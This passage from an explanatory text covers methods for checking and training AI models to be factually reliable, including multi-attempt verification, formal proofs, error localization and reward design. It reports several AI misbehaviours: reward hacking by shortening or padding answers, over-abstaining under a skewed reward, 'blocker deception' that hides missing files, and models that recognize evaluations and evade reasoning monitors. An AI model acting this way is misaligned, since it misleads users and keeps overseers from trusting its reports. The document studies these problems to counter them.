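Shared errors of this kind are common. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those were wrong, including cases where all ten left out something the task required. On the other 775 claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

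These figures imply that a majority vote would get about 57% of all the claims right. A verifier that always recognized a correct answer among the ten attempts would get about 70% right. For the other 30%, all ten attempts were wrong, so getting them right would require new evidence.

### How much does the check improve the work?

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks of office work, which include reports, spreadsheets and code. Every method received ten attempts. The table shows average scores across the five benchmarks.

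| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| A model scores all ten attempts at once | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| A model compares attempts in pairs | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| A verifier with the files but no protocol | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| A verifier with the files but no protocol, plus revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
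| VeriHarness, plus revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| A perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The full procedure gained 6.2 points over a single attempt with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude (6.5 if calculated from the rounded figures in the table). Voting gained less than a point with either model.

Choosing among attempts with VeriHarness raised scores by 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. A verifier that only opened the files achieved about half of that gain, 2.2 points with Gemini and 2.0 with Claude, so a verifier also has to know what to look for. VeriHarness still achieved less than a third of the gain possible from always choosing the best attempt, so it often chose a worse one.

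Language models graded much of this work, but a program graded the spreadsheet benchmark by comparing the cells with a reference workbook. The gains there were still 4.9 and 4.2 points, which suggests that VeriHarness does more than produce text that language models rate highly.

The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time. With Claude, the full system scored 56.1, which fell to 54.3 without the challenger and 52.6 without the resolver. Running both investigations in one context lowered the score only to 55.3. Gemini's scores ranked in the same order.

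Removing the skills lowered Claude's score to 53.8. A skill is a short written instruction about a common fault, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. People wrote the 18 skills in the standard library. When the model revised this library after reading its own graded failures, its score on new tasks rose by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on spreadsheets. One instruction it added, which would help with the clinic's €150, was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches all ten attempts.

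Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and applying the revisions cost about three times as much. These prices don't include the attempts themselves, which cost roughly $4 each (over $100,000 for about 26,000), so ten would cost around $40. That is too much for an ordinary chat reply, but it may be reasonable for a report that could lead to a budget cut.

### Errors that all the attempts share

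VeriHarness helped most when the attempts at a task disagreed. On APEX-Agents with Claude, choosing one of the ten attempts added 6.1 points on the 262 tasks where the answers differed and 0.6 points on the 154 where all ten were the same.

The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it also missed shared errors. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. In the clinic example, it would confirm the €600,000 budget but never check the later claim that the clinic costs more than its neighbour.

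A long collaboration probably makes shared errors more common. The ten attempts in the experiment started from a task and a folder of files. If a model instead wrote ten reports from one conversation that wrongly records 4,000 patients, all ten would probably give €150. The challenger could catch this only if it had something to check the patient count against, such as the patient register in the folder. In the main tests, the verifier had no internet access, so it couldn't look elsewhere.

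### When a program can decide

Programs can check some work conclusively. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

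The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the program could not fail on any input of up to 64 MB, including inputs the fuzz tests had never tried. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

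In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Smith reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but the proof checker checks every line, so people can concentrate on the much shorter statement of what Claude proved. This is a large advantage over a written report, where a reader who distrusts the model has to check each claim.

The proofs, however, cover only 239 test entry points and assume a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most real servers and PCs use x86 processors, which are harder to model, according to Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026). The same library compiled for x86 consists of different instructions, so it needs its own proof.

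A program can also give wrong answers without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the unstated rules for how software should work, and says that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. If a program divides the clinic's budget by the wrong patient count, it still runs, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the mistake.

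The software underneath the proved program may have faults too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of a proved version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The test found a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. A post of the same title on jmason.ie (2026) quotes the overall result that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code, and that both bugs found were outside what the proofs cover. This is strong evidence for the proof, but users would still have been exposed to the bugs.

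The hardest part to check is whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to write, most of the difficulty moves to the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* also reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of careful review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Claude made this easier by building a page that showed each formal statement beside its English version.

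Agents also need a way to organize the work, which a proof checker doesn't provide. When Anthropic had agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, they soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. This map resembles the dependency map for conversations, except that a program checks every proof on it.

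### What do the newest models still miss?

Most reports have no specification that a program could check. The research group Epoch AI tests models on this kind of work by giving them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average of 65%.

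Hong tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues write that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do at work, partly because many include only tasks that are easy to grade and because companies sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use tools.

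A report can also have faults that a source check wouldn't catch. Every number in the clinic report could be right, but the summary could still open with the waiting-room chairs and leave the cost per patient until page nine.

VeriHarness wouldn't settle which finding matters most either. Its verifier looks for evidence, which works for a currency or a date, but no file records which finding is most important, so a person still has to judge that.

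### Tracing a failure back to its cause

The dependency map in the previous section works forward from a premise that the user has withdrawn. But a user who rejects a piece of work may not know what caused the problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a system that starts from the rejected result and works backward to the message the assistant misread.

Locating errors matters because models that can't find an error can often correct it once they know where it is. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found this, and it fits the earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without feedback.

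One example is a flight booking. The assistant asks what departure time works and the user answers "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records "before 6 p.m." From then on, it excludes every flight the user could want. When the user rejects a flight, the assistant learns that something is wrong but not which requirement is wrong.

Loci considers each remaining flight in turn and works out which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if the user wanted that one. It gives flight *x* a weight by multiplying one factor for each requirement:

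- ρ if the flight meets the requirement, where ρ is the assumed chance that the assistant recorded it correctly
- (1 − ρ) × *q* if the flight fails it, where *q* reflects how well a recording error would explain what the assistant wrote down

Dividing each weight by the total gives *b*(*x*), the estimated probability that the user wants flight *x*. (This assumes that all flights were equally likely at the start.) The score of requirement *i* is the combined probability of the flights that it excludes:

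*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*), summed over the flights that fail requirement *i*

A high score means the requirement rules out many plausible choices. The system then compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system keeps the requirement and resumes the conversation. If it is between the two, the system asks the user to confirm the requirement. If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system removes the requirement without asking.

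### The flight booking in numbers

Suppose the assistant has recorded three requirements for a flight: before 6 p.m., direct, and under €200. Only the time requirement is wrong. The user rejects Flight A, the only one that meets all three, which leaves four flights. With ρ = 0.9 and *q* = 1, their weights are as follows.

| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Fails | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
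| B | 19:00 | none | €180 | time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| C | 20:00 | none | €190 | time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| D | 13:00 | one | €120 | direct | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 32% |
| E | 19:30 | none | €260 | time, price | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 4% |

The time requirement scores 0.68 because it excludes B, C and E. The "direct" requirement scores 0.32 and the price requirement 0.04. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because more than one requirement may be wrong.

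With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the assistant asks whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. The user says no, and the assistant removes the requirement. The next-highest score is 0.32, which is below the lower threshold, so the assistant keeps the other two requirements. Flights B and C now fit, and one more question decides between them. The repair takes two extra turns. Starting again would take about four, because the assistant would have to ask about time, stops and price before asking the same final question. It could also misread any of the answers.

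If there were ten evening flights like B and C instead of two, the score for the time would rise to 0.91, and the assistant would remove the requirement without asking, even though the conversation was the same. Loci can give some flights or messages more weight in advance, but this simple form doesn't account for how easy the user's words were to misread.

### How well does Loci work?

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a version of 20 Questions, in which the assistant identifies a hidden item by asking yes/no questions. They planted errors in its record of the answers, so they knew where each one was. When each answer had a 50% chance of an error, the answer Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong in 74.4% of failed games. The strongest alternative, which counts how many items would become possible again if a given answer were removed, was right in 62.8%.

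More than half of the recorded answers in those games were wrong, so random ranking was right 54.9% of the time. At a 10% error rate, Loci scored 50.9% and the counting method 50.0%, while random ranking scored 25.6%. In games with exactly one error, the counting method did slightly better than Loci. Loci's more elaborate calculation is therefore useful mainly when there are several errors.

In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. The difference was largest for places, where Loci averaged 4.0 turns and the best alternative averaged 18.7. When Llama had to find its own errors, it averaged 21.2 turns with the same repair method, compared with 12.5 for Loci.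 Loci performed similarly with Qwen3-8B, but both models are small, and the newest ones may be better at diagnosing their own mistakes.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- The system can list all the possible answers, and the right one is on the list.
- The user wants the same thing throughout, so a rejection means that the assistant misunderstood.
- The system has an estimate of how often its records are right. In the free-form games, changing this estimate from 0.5 to 0.95 had little effect on the number of turns.
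- When the assistant asks the user to confirm a requirement, the answer is reliable.

These assumptions are reasonable for flights, hotels and other choices from a database, but not for a report, which has no list of possible versions. The last assumption also fails in the clinic's case. The assistant correctly recorded the figure of 4,000 patients as the user believed it, so the user would have said yes if the assistant had asked for confirmation at turn 40.

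### Restart, reset or restore?

Restarting discards the whole conversation, although in Morosini and colleagues' tests the restarted assistant kept the fact that its rejected guess was wrong. The table shows the average number of extra turns needed after a failure.

| Test | Restart | Best method that checks one record at a time | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, planted errors | 63.8 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
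| 200 bird species, planted errors | 428.4 | 23.8 | 20.5 |
| 20 Questions, natural errors | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Hotel, restaurant and attraction searches | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Restarting did badly in the games because the assistant kept making mistakes at the same rate. Recovery took 16 turns when errors were planted in 10% of answers and 122 turns when they were planted in half. In the hotel and restaurant searches, every answer after the failure was recorded correctly, so restarting took about 3.2 turns whatever the earlier error rate had been. Removing suspect requirements without asking was faster, at 2.1 turns. Discarding information works well when the assistant can quickly get it back and is unlikely to misread it again.

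A long report is much closer to the first case, because its history may contain a hundred decisions that nobody wants to repeat. A context reset keeps more of them. The user starts a new session and gives the model the current draft, with a short statement of the facts, decisions and open questions that still stand. Much of the improvement from the mediator described earlier came from giving the model a similar restatement of the request. A reset removes old drafts and withdrawn figures from the model's input, but anything missing from the statement is lost, and the model may treat any mistake in it as an instruction.

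Restoring an earlier version changes the file instead of the conversation. It suits sudden damage, which caused most of the loss in DELEGATE-52, provided the system saves a copy before each edit. But it also removes any good work done after the saved version, which somebody then has to put back.

| Method | What survives | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Only what the user provides again | The model makes the same mistake again |
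| Reset the context | The draft and a statement of what stands | The draft or the statement still contains the error |
| Restore a version | The file as it was before the damage, and the whole conversation | Good later edits disappear, and the model repeats an error from the history |
| Remove one requirement or claim | Everything else | The system removes the wrong one, or misses others that depend on it |

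Morosini and colleagues didn't test resets or restored files, so the choice between them depends on where the error is. The clinic's wrong patient count was introduced near the start, so almost every saved version contains it and restoring one would achieve little. It would be better to correct the count and everything in the draft that depends on it before resetting the context. If the reset came first, the old draft would still say "costlier than its neighbour", and the model might treat that as established in the new session.

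If an edit at turn 70 deleted half of the cost table, the file from turn 69 would still have the complete table. The user could copy the table from that version into the current draft and keep everything written since. The model's context would also need a note that the full table is back, because the history still contains the shortened version.

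## Can models be trained to verify what they say?

A check on finished text has to be repeated for every new draft, whereas training changes the model itself, so an improvement would apply to everything it writes afterwards. Developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a program or another model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods depend on which answers earn credit, and most scoring gives no credit for answering "I don't know".

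### Why does ordinary scoring reward guessing?

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right averages *p* points if it answers and none if it abstains, so answering gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, does better on average than abstaining.

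OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination argues that this scoring encourages models to keep guessing when they are unsure. If two models know the same facts, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contained a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

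The paper proposes a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, as in the I-CALM example earlier. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula.) The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

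| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. In the SimpleQA results given earlier, o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini but wrong nearly three times as often. Ordinary scoring puts o4-mini ahead, but subtracting 0.05 points per wrong answer reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 point, both would score below a program that always abstained.

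OpenAI's researchers want each question to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule. Separate hallucination tests would have little influence if the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing. The rule also depends on a model's confidence matching its accuracy. It often does after the first stage of training, as with GPT-4, but later training can weaken the match.

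This is an argument about incentives, and a count of benchmarks can't show how much those incentives affect a model. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a little direct evidence. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, abstained on 23.0% of problems that lacked necessary information. After training with rewards only for right answers, it abstained on 17.4%.

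### How VeriFY teaches a model to doubt its answer

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, present VeriFY, which trains a model to run a routine much like Chain-of-Verification without a special prompt. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics. The system builds a training example, called a trace, in five stages:

1. The model answers the question. It writes "Chicago", which is wrong.
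2. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a question that approaches the same fact from another direction, such as "Which US city was the first to host the Olympics?"
3. The model answers this new question without seeing its first answer. It writes "St. Louis".
4. With that exchange in view, it answers the original question again and writes "St. Louis".
5. The larger model compares the two answers to the original question. They disagree, so the trace ends with an abstention. If they had agreed, it would have ended with the answer.

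The system keeps a trace only if the first answer was right and the two answers agreed, or if the first was wrong and they disagreed. After training on these traces, the model writes the stages itself in a marked-off section before its reply. In the Olympics example, it learns to abstain even though its second answer is correct, because VeriFY trains the model to withhold wrong answers rather than correct them.

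Training on the whole trace would also teach the model to write the wrong answer, "Chicago". Fine-tuning reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens in an example, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. VeriFY leaves the tokens of wrong answers out of this sum, a technique called masking. These tokens stay in the input, so the model can learn how to react to a wrong draft without learning to produce it. Minimal masking leaves out only the wrong answers, while span masking leaves out everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

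The researchers trained eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared VeriFY with two other methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency needs no training. The model answers each question several times and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives the percentages of questions that the four largest models answered right and wrong, in that order. The models abstained on the rest.

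| Model | Original | Knowledge probing | Self-consistency | VeriFY, span masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 62.4 / 6.4 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 52.9 / 7.9 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |

VeriFY reduced Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers by 12 points and its right answers by 2.3 points, a tradeoff most users would accept. The tradeoff was much worse for Llama, whose wrong answers fell by 5.1 points and right answers by 4.1. Knowledge probing usually removed more errors than VeriFY, but it also reduced right answers by 10 to 14 points.

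Which method is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY scores higher than knowledge probing until the penalty reaches about 3.4 points, which is equivalent to requiring 77% confidence before answering. With a penalty of 9, knowledge probing scores 2 points per 100 questions and VeriFY scores −15. A long collaboration may justify a fairly high penalty, because later work can build on a wrong answer, whereas an abstention only means that somebody has to look the fact up.

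Masking helped mainly by stopping the models from abstaining too much, which differs slightly from its purpose. All eight models kept more right answers with either kind of masking than without it, but five gave fewer wrong answers without it.

The models also had to train on traces of their own mistakes. When Qwen2.5 7B trained on traces from Gemma 2 9B, it correctly abstained on only 0.3% of questions, compared with about 21% when it trained on its own. The two models are unsure about different facts and, as Altinisik and colleagues suggest, may also represent uncertainty differently. A developer would therefore have to rebuild the traces for each new model family.

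The gains were smaller on unfamiliar sets of questions. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 44% to 54%. All the test questions are short, and the model answers them from memory, one at a time. In the clinic conversation, though, the first answer, the cross-check and the second answer would probably all copy "4,000 patients" from earlier in the conversation, and the model would find them consistent.

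### Rewarding claims that pass a check

A report has no answer key, but a verifier can score its claims during training. Chen and other researchers at Meta trained a model this way partly because reasoning models, which train heavily on maths and code, were doing worse on facts. On six sets of long-answer questions, a search-based verifier rated as supported 44.7% of the claims by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 55.0% of those by DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

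Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

1. The model writes ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, with its reasoning before each answer. It then learns to imitate the most accurate one.
2. For each of about 4,000 other questions, it writes four new answers.
3. A version of VeriScore splits each answer into claims and checks them against Google results.
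4. A formula turns the results into a reward.
5. Training makes answers that scored above the average of their group of four more likely, and the others less likely.

The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for repeated scoring. Running its searches and model calls in parallel cut the time to under five seconds.

The reward has three parts:

*R* = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

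*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that the verifier supports, so the first part measures accuracy. The second part rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, where *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning generally, developers also subtract a penalty when the trained model drifts too far from the original.

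When training rewarded accuracy and relevance but put no extra weight on detail, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims per answer rose from an average of 23.5 to 29.0, while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. That is a large gain, but the average answer still contained about 11 unsupported claims.

### How can a model game the reward?

The easiest way for a model to raise its accuracy is to say less. An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones earns an accuracy reward of 40 ÷ 51, or 0.78. If the model writes only its 10 safest claims and all of them pass, the reward rises to 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, but the reader loses 30 correct claims. A detail weight of λ = 0.01 hardly changes the gap, but with λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the longer answer scores slightly higher, 1.16 to 1.15.

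This happened in the first stage of training, when the model learned to imitate its most accurate answers. Supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model gamed the reward differently, by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

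The next table compares several versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What the reward counts | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
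| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version that rewarded accuracy and detail scored best on its claims alone, but GPT-4o preferred its answers least often. Adding a reward for relevance, with the same low weight on detail, raised GPT-4o's preference rate from 36.9% to 51.8% but lowered the share of supported claims by 7.4 points. A large weight on detail brought the padding back, though less severely.

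A reward can also fail because its verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the model's drafts contain ten false claims and the verifier catches eight. If training removes seven of those eight and neither of the two it misses, the verifier's error count falls from eight to one, while the real number falls from ten to three. The verifier would now catch only a third of the remaining errors, so it's a poor choice for checking the finished model's work. The claim extractor can miss errors too. In the comparison described earlier, VeriScore's extractor captured only 56% of checkable details, and the reward can't penalize a false detail that never reaches the verifier.

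Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training could fit the model to one verifier's quirks. They used different models to verify answers in training and in the final test, but both ran versions of VeriScore, so a weakness in its design could affect both. They estimated that having people check the results would cost about $4 per answer, and did not do it for that reason.

Other researchers have tried to define what a complete answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for both precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, and recall, the share of the relevant true facts that the answer includes. Nobody has a full list of relevant facts, so the method uses a checklist, prepared in advance, of verified facts the original model could already express. A trained model estimates whether the claims are true, which avoids web searches during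 training. This seems a sensible way to reward a model for using what it knows without pushing it to claim more than it knows.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) writes a separate checklist, or rubric, for each question, using the question and any reference document. For the clinic report, a rubric might require the cost per patient, the comparison with the neighbour and a recommendation. Ten safe sentences about the building would then score very low. But a rubric based on the wrong annual report would reward the wrong comparison.

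Another option is a binary reward. *Only Say What You Know* compares its method with one such reward, based on retrieved evidence, and with a continuous VeriScore reward. A binary reward removes the benefit of padding a flawed answer with true claims. But if an answer passes only when every claim does, shorter answers have an advantage. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with ten passes 60%.

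### Training across several turns

VeriFY and Chen's method both train and test on one request at a time. Neither gives the model any practice at waiting for missing information or at using its own earlier replies. Li, Chen and colleagues built a method for this, RLAAR, around the split-instruction experiment described earlier. It works in three stages:

1. The model solves complete problems, which sets a baseline for its average reward.
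2. The same kinds of problem arrive in two pieces, one per turn. When the average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, the number of pieces rises by one, up to five.
3. The number of pieces then varies at random between one and five.

In 10% of second-stage conversations, the system withholds some of the pieces. The model earns 1 point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain" and 0 if it tries to answer. In the other conversations, it earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model writes every reply itself during training, so an early guess stays in the history and can spoil its later answer, as it would in real use.

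The training data came from 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy before and after training, including on two kinds of task it did not train on.

| Task | All pieces in one message, before | After | One piece per turn, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4% | 87.2% | 72.8% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 60.0% | 63.2% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| Database queries (no training) | 76.0% | 77.6% | 46.1% | 63.2% |
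| Tool calls (no training) | 99.0% | 97.4% | 48.5% | 52.3% |

When the pieces arrived separately, the trained model kept 75.1% of its single-message accuracy on average, up from 62.6% before training. The large gain on database queries suggests that it learned something general about using information from several turns, though tool calls improved much less. When pieces were missing, it identified the request as not yet answerable in 73.4% of conversations, up from 33.5%.

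The amount of practice at abstaining matters a great deal. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training conversations with pieces missing | Accuracy kept when instructions are split | Abstains when pieces are missing |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, a model can earn half the possible points by always abstaining. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 15% of split programming problems before training, so always trying to answer those would have earned about 0.075 points per conversation. Abstaining was a much easier way to earn points, and the model abstained even when it had everything it needed to answer.

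RLAAR also only partly solves the guessing problem. Once all the pieces have arrived, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Training teaches the model to recognize when information is missing, but gives it no incentive to abstain when it can't solve a complete problem. A penalty for wrong final answers might fix this.

Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, worked less well. Qwen3-8B abstained more often, but the share of accuracy it kept barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.7%. Li and colleagues, who tested the effect of erasing a model's earlier replies, mention a related approach: training a model's multi-turn replies to match the stronger answers models give in a single turn. In the clinic's case, a developer could ask for a summary in one message that gives only the correct figure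 of 5,000 patients, then train the model to write the same summary after a conversation in which the user first wrote 4,000 and later corrected it. This would suit reports, which no program can mark right or wrong, but the model would also learn any mistakes in the single-turn summary.

RLAAR's conversations have at most five pieces, and the simulated user never takes anything back, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a project with a hundred turns and several corrections. RLAAR also notes that the method has not been tried on open-ended conversation or factual questions.

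### What do developers report about their newest models?

The training experiments used small open models. For the strongest models, most of the evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish when they release a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures hallucinations using cases that users flagged. These cases are real failures, which is an advantage over trivia questions, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. Nobody would have flagged the clinic's 4,000 patients before someone opened the register. OpenAI's launch announcement also reports that GPT-6 Astra deceives users less than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer misleading claims about its own abilities.

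The card also reports a simulation that is closer to long work, based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging for anyone who delegates work to it, but a model that respects every restriction can still report a wrong number.

Progress on disclosure has been less steady. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception".

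Such an omission can do a lot of damage in a collaboration. If the clinic's patient register won't open and the model takes the count from the annual report without mentioning the problem, the user receives a figure with a working citation and has no reason to look further. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Because the fix is in the instructions, not the model, people who use the models through other software may need to write their own, such as a request to list any files the model could not open.

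Better test scores may also partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a grader will score or monitor the work. A model that does this could disclose every missing file in an obvious test but fewer in ordinary use. A team that depends on disclosure should therefore occasionally remove a file from a real project and check whether the model reports it.

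## What do people do with the checks?

A clinic user who receives a report with flags, quotations and links still has to decide whether to rely on it. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against a source) and reliance (using it in a decision). The user might doubt the figure of 4,000 patients without opening the patient register, or open the register, misread it and keep the figure. Evidence on how often this happens has to come from other studies, because the review is not an experiment.

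### How often do people open the sources?

In ordinary use, people rarely open the sources an AI cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions in US desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site. In July 2025, 1.3% of ChatGPT messages led to such a visit.

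People who use research tools seem to click more. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users clicked a link in at least 15% of paper-search reports. For another kind of report, the click-through rate averaged 5.5% for reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% for those it rated low quality. Since the higher-rated reports got more clicks, many of the clicks probably came from interest in a paper rather than doubt about a claim.

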